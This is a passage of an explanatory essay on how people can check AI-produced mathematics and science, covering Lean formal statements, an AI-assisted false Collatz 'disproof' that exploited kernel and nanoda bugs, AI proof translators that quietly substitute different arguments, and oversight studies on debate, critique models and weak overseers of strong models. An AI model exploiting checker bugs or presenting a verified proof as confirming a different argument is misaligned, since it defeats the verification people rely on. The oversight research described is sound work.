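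A few checks were inconclusive at first. Older versions of two checkers gave no verdict because they couldn't handle one type of definition in the proof, and Lean's kernel was still checking the exported copy that evening. The communities' statement the next day listed the kernel among the checkers that had tested the exported proof.

Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had found the proof. But anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the fastest check in about four minutes. Only the people who had vetted the statement needed to know anything about the zeta function, so many more people were qualified to judge whether the proof was correct than could have produced it or even followed it. Afterwards, mathematicians began the separate job of understanding the proof.

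### When reading the statement takes an expert

Buzzard shows how easily a formal statement can go wrong. His example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

Lean would compile this statement but reject any proof of it, and would accept a one-line disproof. Such a disproof is a risk whenever people ask an AI system to prove or disprove a conjecture, as Epoch AI does in a benchmark of 68 open Erdős problems. AI wrote the formal statements of 18 of them. Epoch AI found no errors in its initial review, but said it wasn't expert in Lean and was looking for people who are.

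A formal statement can also be too weak. If it assumes something the original theorem doesn't, a valid proof may establish much less than people think. *AIProver* (2026) describes a system that translates mathematics into Lean. The system compares the two versions clause by clause, then looks for anything in the formal one that the original doesn't require. The paper lists common mistakes that "all survive the compiler", such as using a constant whose name resembles the right one.

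In the Fermat example, any mathematician who knows Lean could spot the problem in two lines of code. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, is much harder to check. One proposal uses more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib just to state the conjecture, because the library lacks several of the concepts involved.

The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetries, raises the same difficulty. It says that every such group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. In October the company Axiom announced a formal proof. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, in an AI-written library called Tau Ceti. He hadn't met anybody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, and he considers the proof itself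 by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

The proof is good evidence against some mistakes in the definitions. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list. The statement would then be false, and a sound checker shouldn't accept any proof of it. But a faulty definition that added extra groups to the list could go unnoticed, because the list would still include every finite simple group.

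For the Hodge conjecture, even this evidence isn't available yet. If an AI system proved the formal version, someone would have to read the 10,000 lines to find out whether it had solved the famous problem or whether there was a mistake somewhere in them.

### How much of OpenAI's release Lean has checked

The 722 AI-written manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 deal with 372 mathematical problems. Estimates of how much of this work Lean has checked range from 22% to 45%. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) gives the lowest figure and Xena the highest, with Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, in between. They were counting different things:

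| Source | Date | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actu Alt Plus | 8 October | 162 of 722 (22%) | Manuscripts whose main result Lean has checked |
| Leech and colleagues | 10 October | 42% | Apparently problems, out of 372, with a complete Lean proof |
| Xena | 12 November | About 45% of 722 | Manuscripts that come with some Lean code |
| Xena | 12 November | 290 | Theorems that come with Lean code |

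The first two figures agree fairly well. If the 162 manuscripts each dealt with a different problem, they would cover 44% of the 372 problems. The November figures are higher partly because they include manuscripts with any Lean code. OpenAI also said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it would keep adding formal proofs, so some of the difference may be real growth.

Including some Lean code is a much lower standard than checking the main result. For about 38 of the 290 theorems (13%), the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard stresses that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. He guesses that the company published while some of the formal proofs were incomplete.

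That leaves about 250 theorems whose code does state the main result. In October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Some should be easy to confirm. The statement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, for example, takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own zeta function. In November Buzzard said that people still hadn't worked systematically through his four questions for this release, though he had no reason to expect bad news.

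OpenAI had warned that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day of the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a wrong sign had ruined an argument in one of them and that the other two depended on it.

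None of the three had Lean code, but this is very weak evidence that formal checking prevents errors. About 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code in November, so even if Lean made no difference, a single error had at least a 55% chance of turning up in one of those. The better reason to trust the formally checked results is that a wrong sign would normally stop a formal proof from compiling.

### A correct theorem with an unchecked paper

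Even if the formal statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a faulty proof of a true theorem into Lean. The theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The faulty proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original equals 1. The model produced a valid Lean proof using the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Anyone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the written proof was correct.

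Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the code put different limits on the same quantity and reach them by different arguments.

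This happens because an AI system that translates a proof usually only has to produce a version that Lean accepts. It can repair an error or switch to another argument, and it has to do one or the other if the written proof is wrong. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve the problem, since somebody would still have to check that its argument matches the one in the original proof.

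Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the Navier–Stokes theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But a mathematician who uses the paper's version of the lemma in other work is relying on something Lean hasn't checked, so the paper needs referees as much as any other.

They also argue that no algorithm can faithfully translate all mathematical writing, because resolving its ambiguities can require solving problems that no algorithm can solve. This argument concerns the worst possible cases and has little bearing on ordinary papers, whose authors can reword an ambiguous sentence. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) offers a more practical approach, which splits a written proof into segments and formalizes them. The checker then tests the argument that people will read, rather than any proof of the whole theorem that a program happens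 to find.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

All this assumes that the checker works, but in July 2026 it accepted a false proof. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add 1 when it's odd, you will eventually reach 1. It seems to be true, but nobody had proved it. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda.

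de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. Lean lets authors define new types of object by giving rules for building them. In some complicated definitions, the kernel dropped any ingredient that the rules never mentioned, and so never checked it. An author could hide nonsense there and use it to prove a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the same trick could "prove" any statement at all. After Kiran Gopinathan reported a short version of the problem on 28 July, the developers had a fix within an hour.

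Nanoda did check the part that the kernel had skipped, but an unrelated bug meant it didn't check the name of a type in one kind of expression. Its developers had fixed this a week before the Lean bug was reported, but the disproof passed an older version. The disproof put the kind of expression that this version would accept exactly where the kernel didn't check. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

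The two programs had different bugs, so this failure differs from that of referees who share a blind spot. Accidental errors would rarely get past both programs, but an AI system could search for something that both will accept. So far this danger is mostly theoretical. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

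Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof checker Isabelle, drew a harsher conclusion in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He wrote that Lean's kernel does too much, and that he knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura gave a partial answer two days later. A researcher at OpenAI had used a security-focused AI to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Paulson's point about the kernel's size still stands, because a smaller program has less code that could contain bugs.

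Lean's developers then proved that a checker was sound. Claude wrote the checker, con-leche, and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that con-leche accepts only mathematics that makes sense within ordinary set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says this eliminates programming mistakes in the checker. The proof doesn't rule out faults in the software that compiles and runs con-leche. To guard against those, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method.

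DeMillo and Lipton's question of who checks the checker remains partly open. Claude wrote both the Riemann proof and the proof that con-leche is sound, and Lean's official kernel checked the soundness proof. But the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, none of which Claude wrote, also accepted the Riemann proof. The theorem would be in doubt only if its proof exploited undiscovered faults in all these programs at once, including con-leche, which has its own soundness proof. This makes the checking far more reliable than any panel of human referees has been.

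### What experts still have to read

If the checker is sound, people only have to read the formal statement and the definitions it depends on, which can be a small fraction of the work. For ten results that OpenAI released in August, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages. At that point, only AI agents had reviewed them.

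Nobody needs to check definitions that appear only inside the proof. An AI system can invent any concept along the way. A badly chosen concept may keep the system from proving the final statement, but it can't make a false statement pass the check. The statement therefore gets no harder to read as the proof gets more sophisticated. So for the correctness of theorems that people can already state, the checking advantage has no limit, and the pool of judges needn't shrink however far AI surpasses mathematicians.

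But reading a formal statement takes knowledge of both Lean and the subject. An expert on the sporadic groups who can't read Lean can't check Tau Ceti's definitions, and neither can a Lean programmer who knows nothing about the groups. Few people may have both kinds of knowledge, so for some theorems, fewer people may be able to check the formal statement than to judge the same theorem in an ordinary paper.

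This shortage is easier to deal with than a shortage of referees. Experts can vet a definition before anybody has a proof, when they aren't rushed and no famous result is at stake, and everyone can then reuse it. They can also test the definition by asking for formal proofs of facts they already know, such as the number of elements in each sporadic group. A wrong definition would probably fail such a test.

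Vetting in advance works only for concepts that people already have. Suppose an AI system develops a new theory and states a theorem about objects it defined itself. Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from the definitions, but somebody still has to work out what the definitions mean and whether they describe anything worth studying. Even in familiar mathematics, definitions may accumulate faster than people can check them. Tau Ceti already has over 3 million lines, more than Mathlib's 2.5 million, and de Moura reports that Lean users are proposing libraries of more than a billion lines.

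## Experiments and outcomes as the judge

Few claims outside mathematics come with a proof that a program can check. But people can often judge a prediction by waiting to see whether it comes true, even if they don't know how it was made.

Some of the best hurricane forecasts now come from an AI model that experts can't fully explain. Google DeepMind trained it on global atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms. Meteorologists had thought that predicting a storm's strength required very detailed data, but this model uses data about 100 times coarser than traditional models need. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) calls it an open question how the model does so well. James Franklin, formerly of the US National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find patterns "that a person could not extract on their own".

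Forecasters can score a hurricane forecast without such insight by measuring the distance between the storm's predicted and actual centres. Up to 6 September 2026, the AI hurricane model had smaller errors than any other publicly available model, and its errors were up to 30% smaller than those of the official US forecasts for five days ahead (Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026)). It had also beaten the official forecasts at most ranges in 2025. It only matched them in predicting storms' strength, where a method that combines several models did best.

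The official forecasters work with Google DeepMind and can use its forecasts, but they still made larger errors than its model. This was partly because they deliberately give up some accuracy to keep their forecast steady, since people who have to order evacuations need one that doesn't swing every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, the model had smaller errors overall, but its predicted track jumped around. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. The storm's actual path could be used to measure each forecast's errors, but people still had to decide how much steadiness matters.

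### Hidden answers

In 1994, researchers set up a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) to test predictions of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Every two years, the organizers collect proteins whose shapes a laboratory has worked out, or soon will, but has not published. Competitors see only the sequence of each protein's building blocks and must submit a predicted shape before a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured shapes. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and roughly measures how much of the predicted protein is in the right place.

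In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 in CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures. The organizers consider a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement. One of AlphaFold's predictions also helped Andrei Lupas and his colleagues in Germany, who had spent about ten years trying to work out a protein's shape from X-ray data. With the prediction as a starting point, they did it in half an hour. Although they hadn't been able to find the shape themselves, they could confirm it because it accounted for their data.

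Medicine offers a similar test when doctors already know what was wrong with a patient. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) reports how Microsoft tested its diagnosis system, MAI-DxO, on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or an AI system starts with a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before naming a disease. One language model answers from the case file and invents plausible results for any tests the original doctors didn't run. Another compares the final diagnosis with the published one. A diagnosis counts as correct if acting on it would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged.

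In results published in October 2026, Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO was right in 83% of cases. Physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and web searches and in 22% without them, according to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). On a separate set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The gap was smaller in another study of emergency diagnosis, where an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55% (Semafor, *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses*, 2026).

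Physicians who miss most of these diagnoses would have trouble judging the system's answers on their own, but given the published diagnoses, they only have to recognize whether the two describe the same disease. When Microsoft's physicians checked 112 of the model's gradings in 2025, they disagreed with five.

The comparison is less impressive than it looks because the physicians were generalists, and hospitals would normally send such patients to specialists. None of the 304 patients was healthy, so the test can't show how often the system diagnoses disease in healthy people. It also didn't establish whether patients would do better with the system, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

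### What makes a test clean

Hurricane forecasts and CASP predictions are fixed before anyone can compare them with the answer. This matters especially for AI, because a system that produces thousands of hypotheses can nearly always find one that fits afterwards. If 1,000 false hypotheses each have a 5% chance of matching the data by luck, about 50 will match. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for a central register where people record every AI-generated hypothesis before testing it.

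The medical test is weaker in this respect, because the journal had already published the diagnoses and they might have been in a model's training data. Nori and colleagues guarded against this by setting aside the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. In 2025 their system did about as well on these as on the older cases.

A clean test also needs many repetitions. If one forecaster beats another in 6 out of 10 independent cases, that is weak evidence of greater skill, because an equally skilled forecaster would win at least 6 by chance 38% of the time. For at least 60 wins out of 100, the figure is about 3%. Successive forecasts of the same storm tend to share errors, so a hundred forecasts covering three storms provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones.

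The results also have to arrive quickly enough for people to learn from them, and everyone has to accept the measure. Hurricane forecasters find out within days how many miles off their forecasts were, and few people would dispute that measure.

### When experts have to interpret the result

In November 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. It had attempted 58 compounds that computer calculations predicted would be stable. Robots mixed and heated powders, then X-rayed the products. Crystals scatter X-rays at angles that depend on how their atoms are spaced, so the pattern can be used to identify a compound. Software decided whether each pattern matched the intended compound.

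Within months, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the X-ray patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. Some of the software's matches were poor, and the critics thought many of the products were already known. The calculations had assumed that each kind of atom would have its own place in the crystal. But two metals can share the same places at random, and the result is often a known compound with a very similar pattern. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab, accepted that people could analyse the patterns more carefully, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

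The disagreement was over what the X-ray patterns meant. Nobody disputed that the robots had made the powders or that the X-ray machine had worked. It took specialists in crystals to notice the problem. Ding and colleagues cite the dispute as a case where success depended on identifying the products reliably.

AI can do some of this interpretation. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude analysed two sets of raw files from a contract laboratory in 23 and 19 minutes. It put a sample's purity at 96.4%, close to the laboratory's 96.33%. But that was a routine measurement with a known answer, whereas the A-Lab's software failed on materials that were supposed to be new.

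Anthropic's announcement on 23 September 2026 that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system leaves experts with even more to do. About 950 AI agents searched a huge DNA database (Bassi, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*). One of them noticed a series of repeated sequences "by eye" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

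Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes repeats that anyone with the database can confirm. But at the time of the announcement, Anthropic's own experts didn't know what the system does, and they can't find out from a DNA search. The history of CRISPR suggests that finding out could take a while. Japanese researchers noticed its repeats in 1987, but no experiment showed that they help bacteria fight viruses until 2007. The announcement also introduces a laboratory that Anthropic built to test such findings, which may shorten the wait.

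No experiment can show that the discovery was new, either. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. Only people who knew about the unpublished work could have noticed the overlap.

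### Blaming the detector or the theory

Harry Collins, the sociologist who passed as a gravitational-wave physicist, thinks experiments can run into a deeper problem he calls the "experimenter's regress". His main example is Joseph Weber, who announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. Either Weber was wrong or their detectors weren't good enough. To find out which, physicists need a detector they know is good, but they can't know that without already knowing whether there are waves for it to detect.

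Most physicists had rejected Weber's claim by the mid-1970s. Collins argues that the experiments alone couldn't force this conclusion. The philosopher Allan Franklin thinks the physicists had good reasons, including mistakes in Weber's analysis. For example, Weber reported that his detector and another group's had picked up signals at the same moments, but because of a time-zone mix-up, the signals were actually four hours apart.

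Later physicists greatly reduced the problem by testing their detectors with fake signals. In 2010 a few members of the LIGO project secretly added a fake gravitational wave to its data. Their colleagues found it, analysed it for months and drafted a paper before learning that it was fake. So when LIGO reported a real wave in 2016, there was already good evidence that its detectors and scientists could recognize one. An AI system that reports an effect with a new kind of instrument would need a similar test, and somebody would have to know what a realistic fake looks like.

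Even a reliable measurement may not show which belief is wrong. The philosophers Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine pointed out that scientists never test a hypothesis alone, because every prediction also depends on other assumptions. In the 19th century, the planet Uranus strayed from the path Newton's law of gravity predicted. The law could have been wrong, but Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where he said it would be. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, but nobody found the planet he proposed. This time Newton's law was wrong, and Einstein explained the orbit in 1915 with a new theory of gravity.

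When an AI-generated hypothesis fails in the laboratory, researchers have to work out why. A drug may have failed because the idea behind it was wrong, or because of the dose or the type of cell. Bisht and colleagues doubt that current AI systems are good at telling which explanation is right. If a battery material conducts electricity less well than predicted, the assumed mechanism may be wrong, but they say current systems discard such results as noise.

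### How often AI's ideas work in the laboratory

Several groups have published success rates for AI-generated designs. In June 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported that nearly 16% of the antibodies its model designed attached to their targets. It tested up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets. If every design had the same independent 16% chance of attaching, testing 20 designs per target would produce at least one success for about 97% of targets. But Chai found a success for only half, so the model must have done well on some targets and badly on others. A different choice of targets could have produced a very different rate.

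In September 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that 16 of about 300 virus genomes designed with AI produced viruses that could infect bacteria. They had generated thousands of genomes and chosen which to test using filters that favoured resemblance to a known virus. The 5% success rate therefore reflects the model and the filters together, and nobody knows how many of the untested genomes would have worked.

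Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, asked Google's AI co-scientist for drugs that might reduce liver scarring and added two suggestions of his own. Two of the system's three suggestions worked in lab-grown liver tissue, and neither of his did. The comparison is fair but tiny. Given that two of the five drugs worked, there would be a 30% chance that both came from the system even if it were no better than Peltz at choosing drugs.

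In 2026 AI systems took over more of the selection. Anthropic asked Claude to design binders, small proteins that latch onto a target, as many drugs do. Claude chose where on each target to attach, ran existing design programs and screened the results. People still supplied a protocol of roughly 16,000 words (eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*). Laboratory tests confirmed some of the designs, and Anthropic said they beat human experts' designs in some cases (The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*). A case study in the adaptyvbio newsletter rates Claude "at least expert-level" at running protein design tools. This is a smaller claim than being able to cure diseases, because a protein that sticks to its target in a dish can still fail as a medicine.

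### More ideas than anyone can test

Even perfect experiments can judge only the ideas that somebody tests. In November 2023 Google DeepMind published 380,000 crystals that its AI predicted would be stable. The A-Lab tried to make 58 compounds in 17 days, and at that rate it would need about 300 years to try all 380,000. A hundred such laboratories could do it in about three years, but somebody would still have to interpret their X-ray patterns.

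Someone therefore has to choose what to test. Suppose a model proposes 10,000 hypotheses, of which 1% are true, and a laboratory can test 100. Its test gives a positive result for 90% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. The laboratory can pick hypotheses at random or filter them first. Both filters in the table keep half of the true hypotheses, but the stricter one removes more of the false ones.

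| How the laboratory picks 100 hypotheses | True hypotheses tested | Positive results | Share of positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 6 | 15% |
| Filter that keeps 5% of false hypotheses | 9 | 13 | 65% |
| Filter that keeps 0.5% of false hypotheses | 50 | 47 | 95% |

The laboratory's test is equally accurate in every row, but the reliability of a positive result depends heavily on the filter. Even with the stricter filter, half of the true hypotheses never reach the laboratory.

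If experts do the filtering, the limits of their judgment still matter, but at an earlier stage, where nobody can see their mistakes. They may also be worse at filtering than a machine. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which a model trained on chemists' unpublished failed experiments was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. The model's advantage came from the records of those failures, which most AI models lack because journals rarely publish them.

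Many of the hypotheses that AI systems propose may also be similar to one another. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two fields of science and found that the models converged on similar answers. A thousand similar hypotheses may all be wrong for the same reason, so researchers could learn little more from testing a hundred of them than from testing one.

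The shortage of tests varies widely between fields. Biologists can mix thousands of protein designs in one tube and sort out the ones that bind, while a single attempt to make a new battery material can take months. Bisht and colleagues warn that this pushes research towards whatever is easy to measure. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who use AI publish three times as many papers but that AI use narrows the range of topics studied by about 5%.

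### Outcomes that come too late or only once

Robots can run more experiments at once, but they can't make a ten-year effect appear in one year. Researchers often measure something quicker instead, which can be badly misleading. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but in a large American trial, 63 of 755 patients taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. An AI system that designed treatments to suppress irregular heartbeats could have scored very well with these drugs.

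Disagreements about rare disasters take even longer to settle. Suppose one AI system puts a dam's chance of failing at 1 in 1,000 a year and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. The dam has a 95% chance of surviving the next 50 years if the first is right, and a 99.5% chance if the second is. So 50 years without a failure would give people hardly any more reason to believe one system than the other. Engineers can learn more from cracks and near misses, but they have to judge how closely these are related to a collapse.

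After a one-off decision, such as whether to go to war, nobody can observe what the alternative would have led to. A single result is also a poor guide to the quality of a forecast. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 80% while another says 60%. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Over many such events, the first forecaster averages 0.16 and the second 0.20. But one time in five the event doesn't happen, and then the second forecaster gets the better score.

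People can still check an adviser's record on similar decisions. But when a decision is unusual, someone has to judge which past cases are similar enough to count.

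## Can AI help weaker judges assess stronger work?

When no outcome will settle a question in time, people have to judge the work itself. An AI assistant could help by pointing out a flaw, supplying a missing fact or arguing the other side. If this lets people judge harder work than they could alone, it raises their checking advantage. But the help would have to improve as fast as the work does to keep people qualified however good AI becomes.

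### Non-experts with a chatbot

In 2022 Bowman and colleagues developed an idea that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. Cotra called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between the participants' and the specialists'. In one of Cotra's examples, people with no medical training try to get reliable medical advice from a model. Doctors check the advice only once the participants believe their method works. If the doctors find mistakes, the researchers try another method.

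Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with multiple-choice questions whose answers were already known, so no specialists took part. One set of questions came mostly from school, university and professional exams. For the other, participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words, too long to read in that time. They could chat with a model that often made mistakes.

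| Who answered | Exam questions right | Story questions right |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78% | 86% |
| Experts or unhurried readers (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than the model alone, so they weren't just copying its answers. They learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic. Some asked about each possible answer in a new conversation to check whether the model's responses were consistent.

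The experiment reported results from only four people per task. The researchers left out a fifth person from each group who did better alone than the model did. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which helped them learn what tactics worked. People judging superhuman work wouldn't have that feedback.

Help from the model also made people overconfident. On the exam questions, the group's combined vote gave 99% confidence to 84 answers, but only 81% of those were right. It is hard to rely on people who can't tell when they are wrong, even if the help makes them right more often.

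### Written critiques

An AI assistant can also review the work before the judge does. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to comment on code written by ChatGPT. To get code with known errors, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the training rewarded CriticGPT for writing the kind they preferred.

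CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For errors ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

But CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. When reviewers started from its comments and deleted the bad ones, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. As in the AI-assisted review of FrontierMath, people could confirm flaws they would probably have missed without AI.

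CriticGPT also reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated flawless. Most of these weren't about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person agreed that it was serious in 24% of cases. Second reviewers who saw no critique found a serious problem in only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some reviewers may also have believed in problems that CriticGPT invented.

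An assistant may not need to match the general ability of the model it checks. McAleese and colleagues estimated that a model without CriticGPT's specialized training would need about 30 times as much computing power in pretraining to miss as few bugs. However, they tested only short pieces of code, and deliberately inserted bugs differ from the mistakes models make on their own.

### Two models argue before a judge

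In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems debate a question in front of a weaker judge. They hoped a false answer would be harder to defend against an equally able opponent looking for its flaws. The idea is related to interactive proofs, but the judge hears ordinary arguments. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time.

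*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. The debaters argued for three rounds, and a program marked which of their quotations came from the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing a single adviser and 60% with no help. For model judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

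Model judges became more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. One reason may be that an opponent can bring up evidence that an adviser might leave out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with human advisers, in which many of the judges' errors occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

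Hiding a story from a judge is a poor way to simulate a lack of expertise, though. Anybody can understand a decisive quotation from a story, but a novice may not understand the decisive line of a proof even when shown it.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested weaker models as judges on nine tasks, including mathematics and graduate-level science. Debate between two models beat advice from a single model on every task. But when the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. So debate helped least when the debaters had more skill than the judge but not more information, which is the case that matters for superhuman work.

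A more recent experiment, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), found that debate can help even then. One model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model, which sees the same problem as the other two, then decides whether the solution is right.

In three of the five model pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher when they heard from both a proposer and a critic than when they heard only the proposer. The score gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. In one of these pairings, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, while the stronger model could solve 62.5%. The critic helped mainly by leading judges to accept fewer wrong solutions.

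In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge often summarized the critic's claims instead of checking them. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit beyond that of a single critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the tasks could all be marked by a program.

The weakest judges may do better when their advisers cooperate instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has two advisers work through their differences step by step. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but lowered those of two stronger judges by about 3%. These figures come from one pair of advisers.

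### How success changes with the gap

Engels and colleagues estimated how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap in ability between an overseer and the model it oversees grows. They rated models on a version of the Elo scale used in chess, where a gap of 400 points means that people prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven. They then had the models play four games in which a weaker overseer tries to reach the right verdict or stop a stronger opponent.

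Their estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. A chain can cover a large gap in small steps, but it fails if any link fails. A chain of five links that each work 90% of the time works only 59% of the time.

Even with the best number of links, Engels and colleagues estimated that overseers would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate at a gap of 400 points, and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three games, which included finding a deliberate flaw in a program. Success fell further as the gap grew. The debate figure is close to the 50% that a judge would get by tossing a coin, whereas a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins.

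These projections come from simplified games between early 2025 models, so the exact figures mean little now. It matters more whether the help judges get improves as fast as the work they assess. In Engels and colleagues' debates, more capable judges were right more often, but more capable debaters made little difference. That is discouraging, because people won't become more capable as AI does. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues found instead that the same judge did better with more capable debaters, although the effect in Kenton's study was modest.

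Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2022 finding that larger models produce work that is harder to criticize but are also better critics. If their skill as critics grows at least as fast as the difficulty of criticizing their work, the pool of judges could stay large. If it doesn't, AI assistance would only delay the point at which no qualified judges remain. Nobody knows which is true for work that exceeds what the best experts can do.

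### Learning from a weak teacher

All these methods try to improve the judge's verdicts. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a strong model could learn to do a task well from a weak judge's flawed verdicts. Their experiment had three steps:

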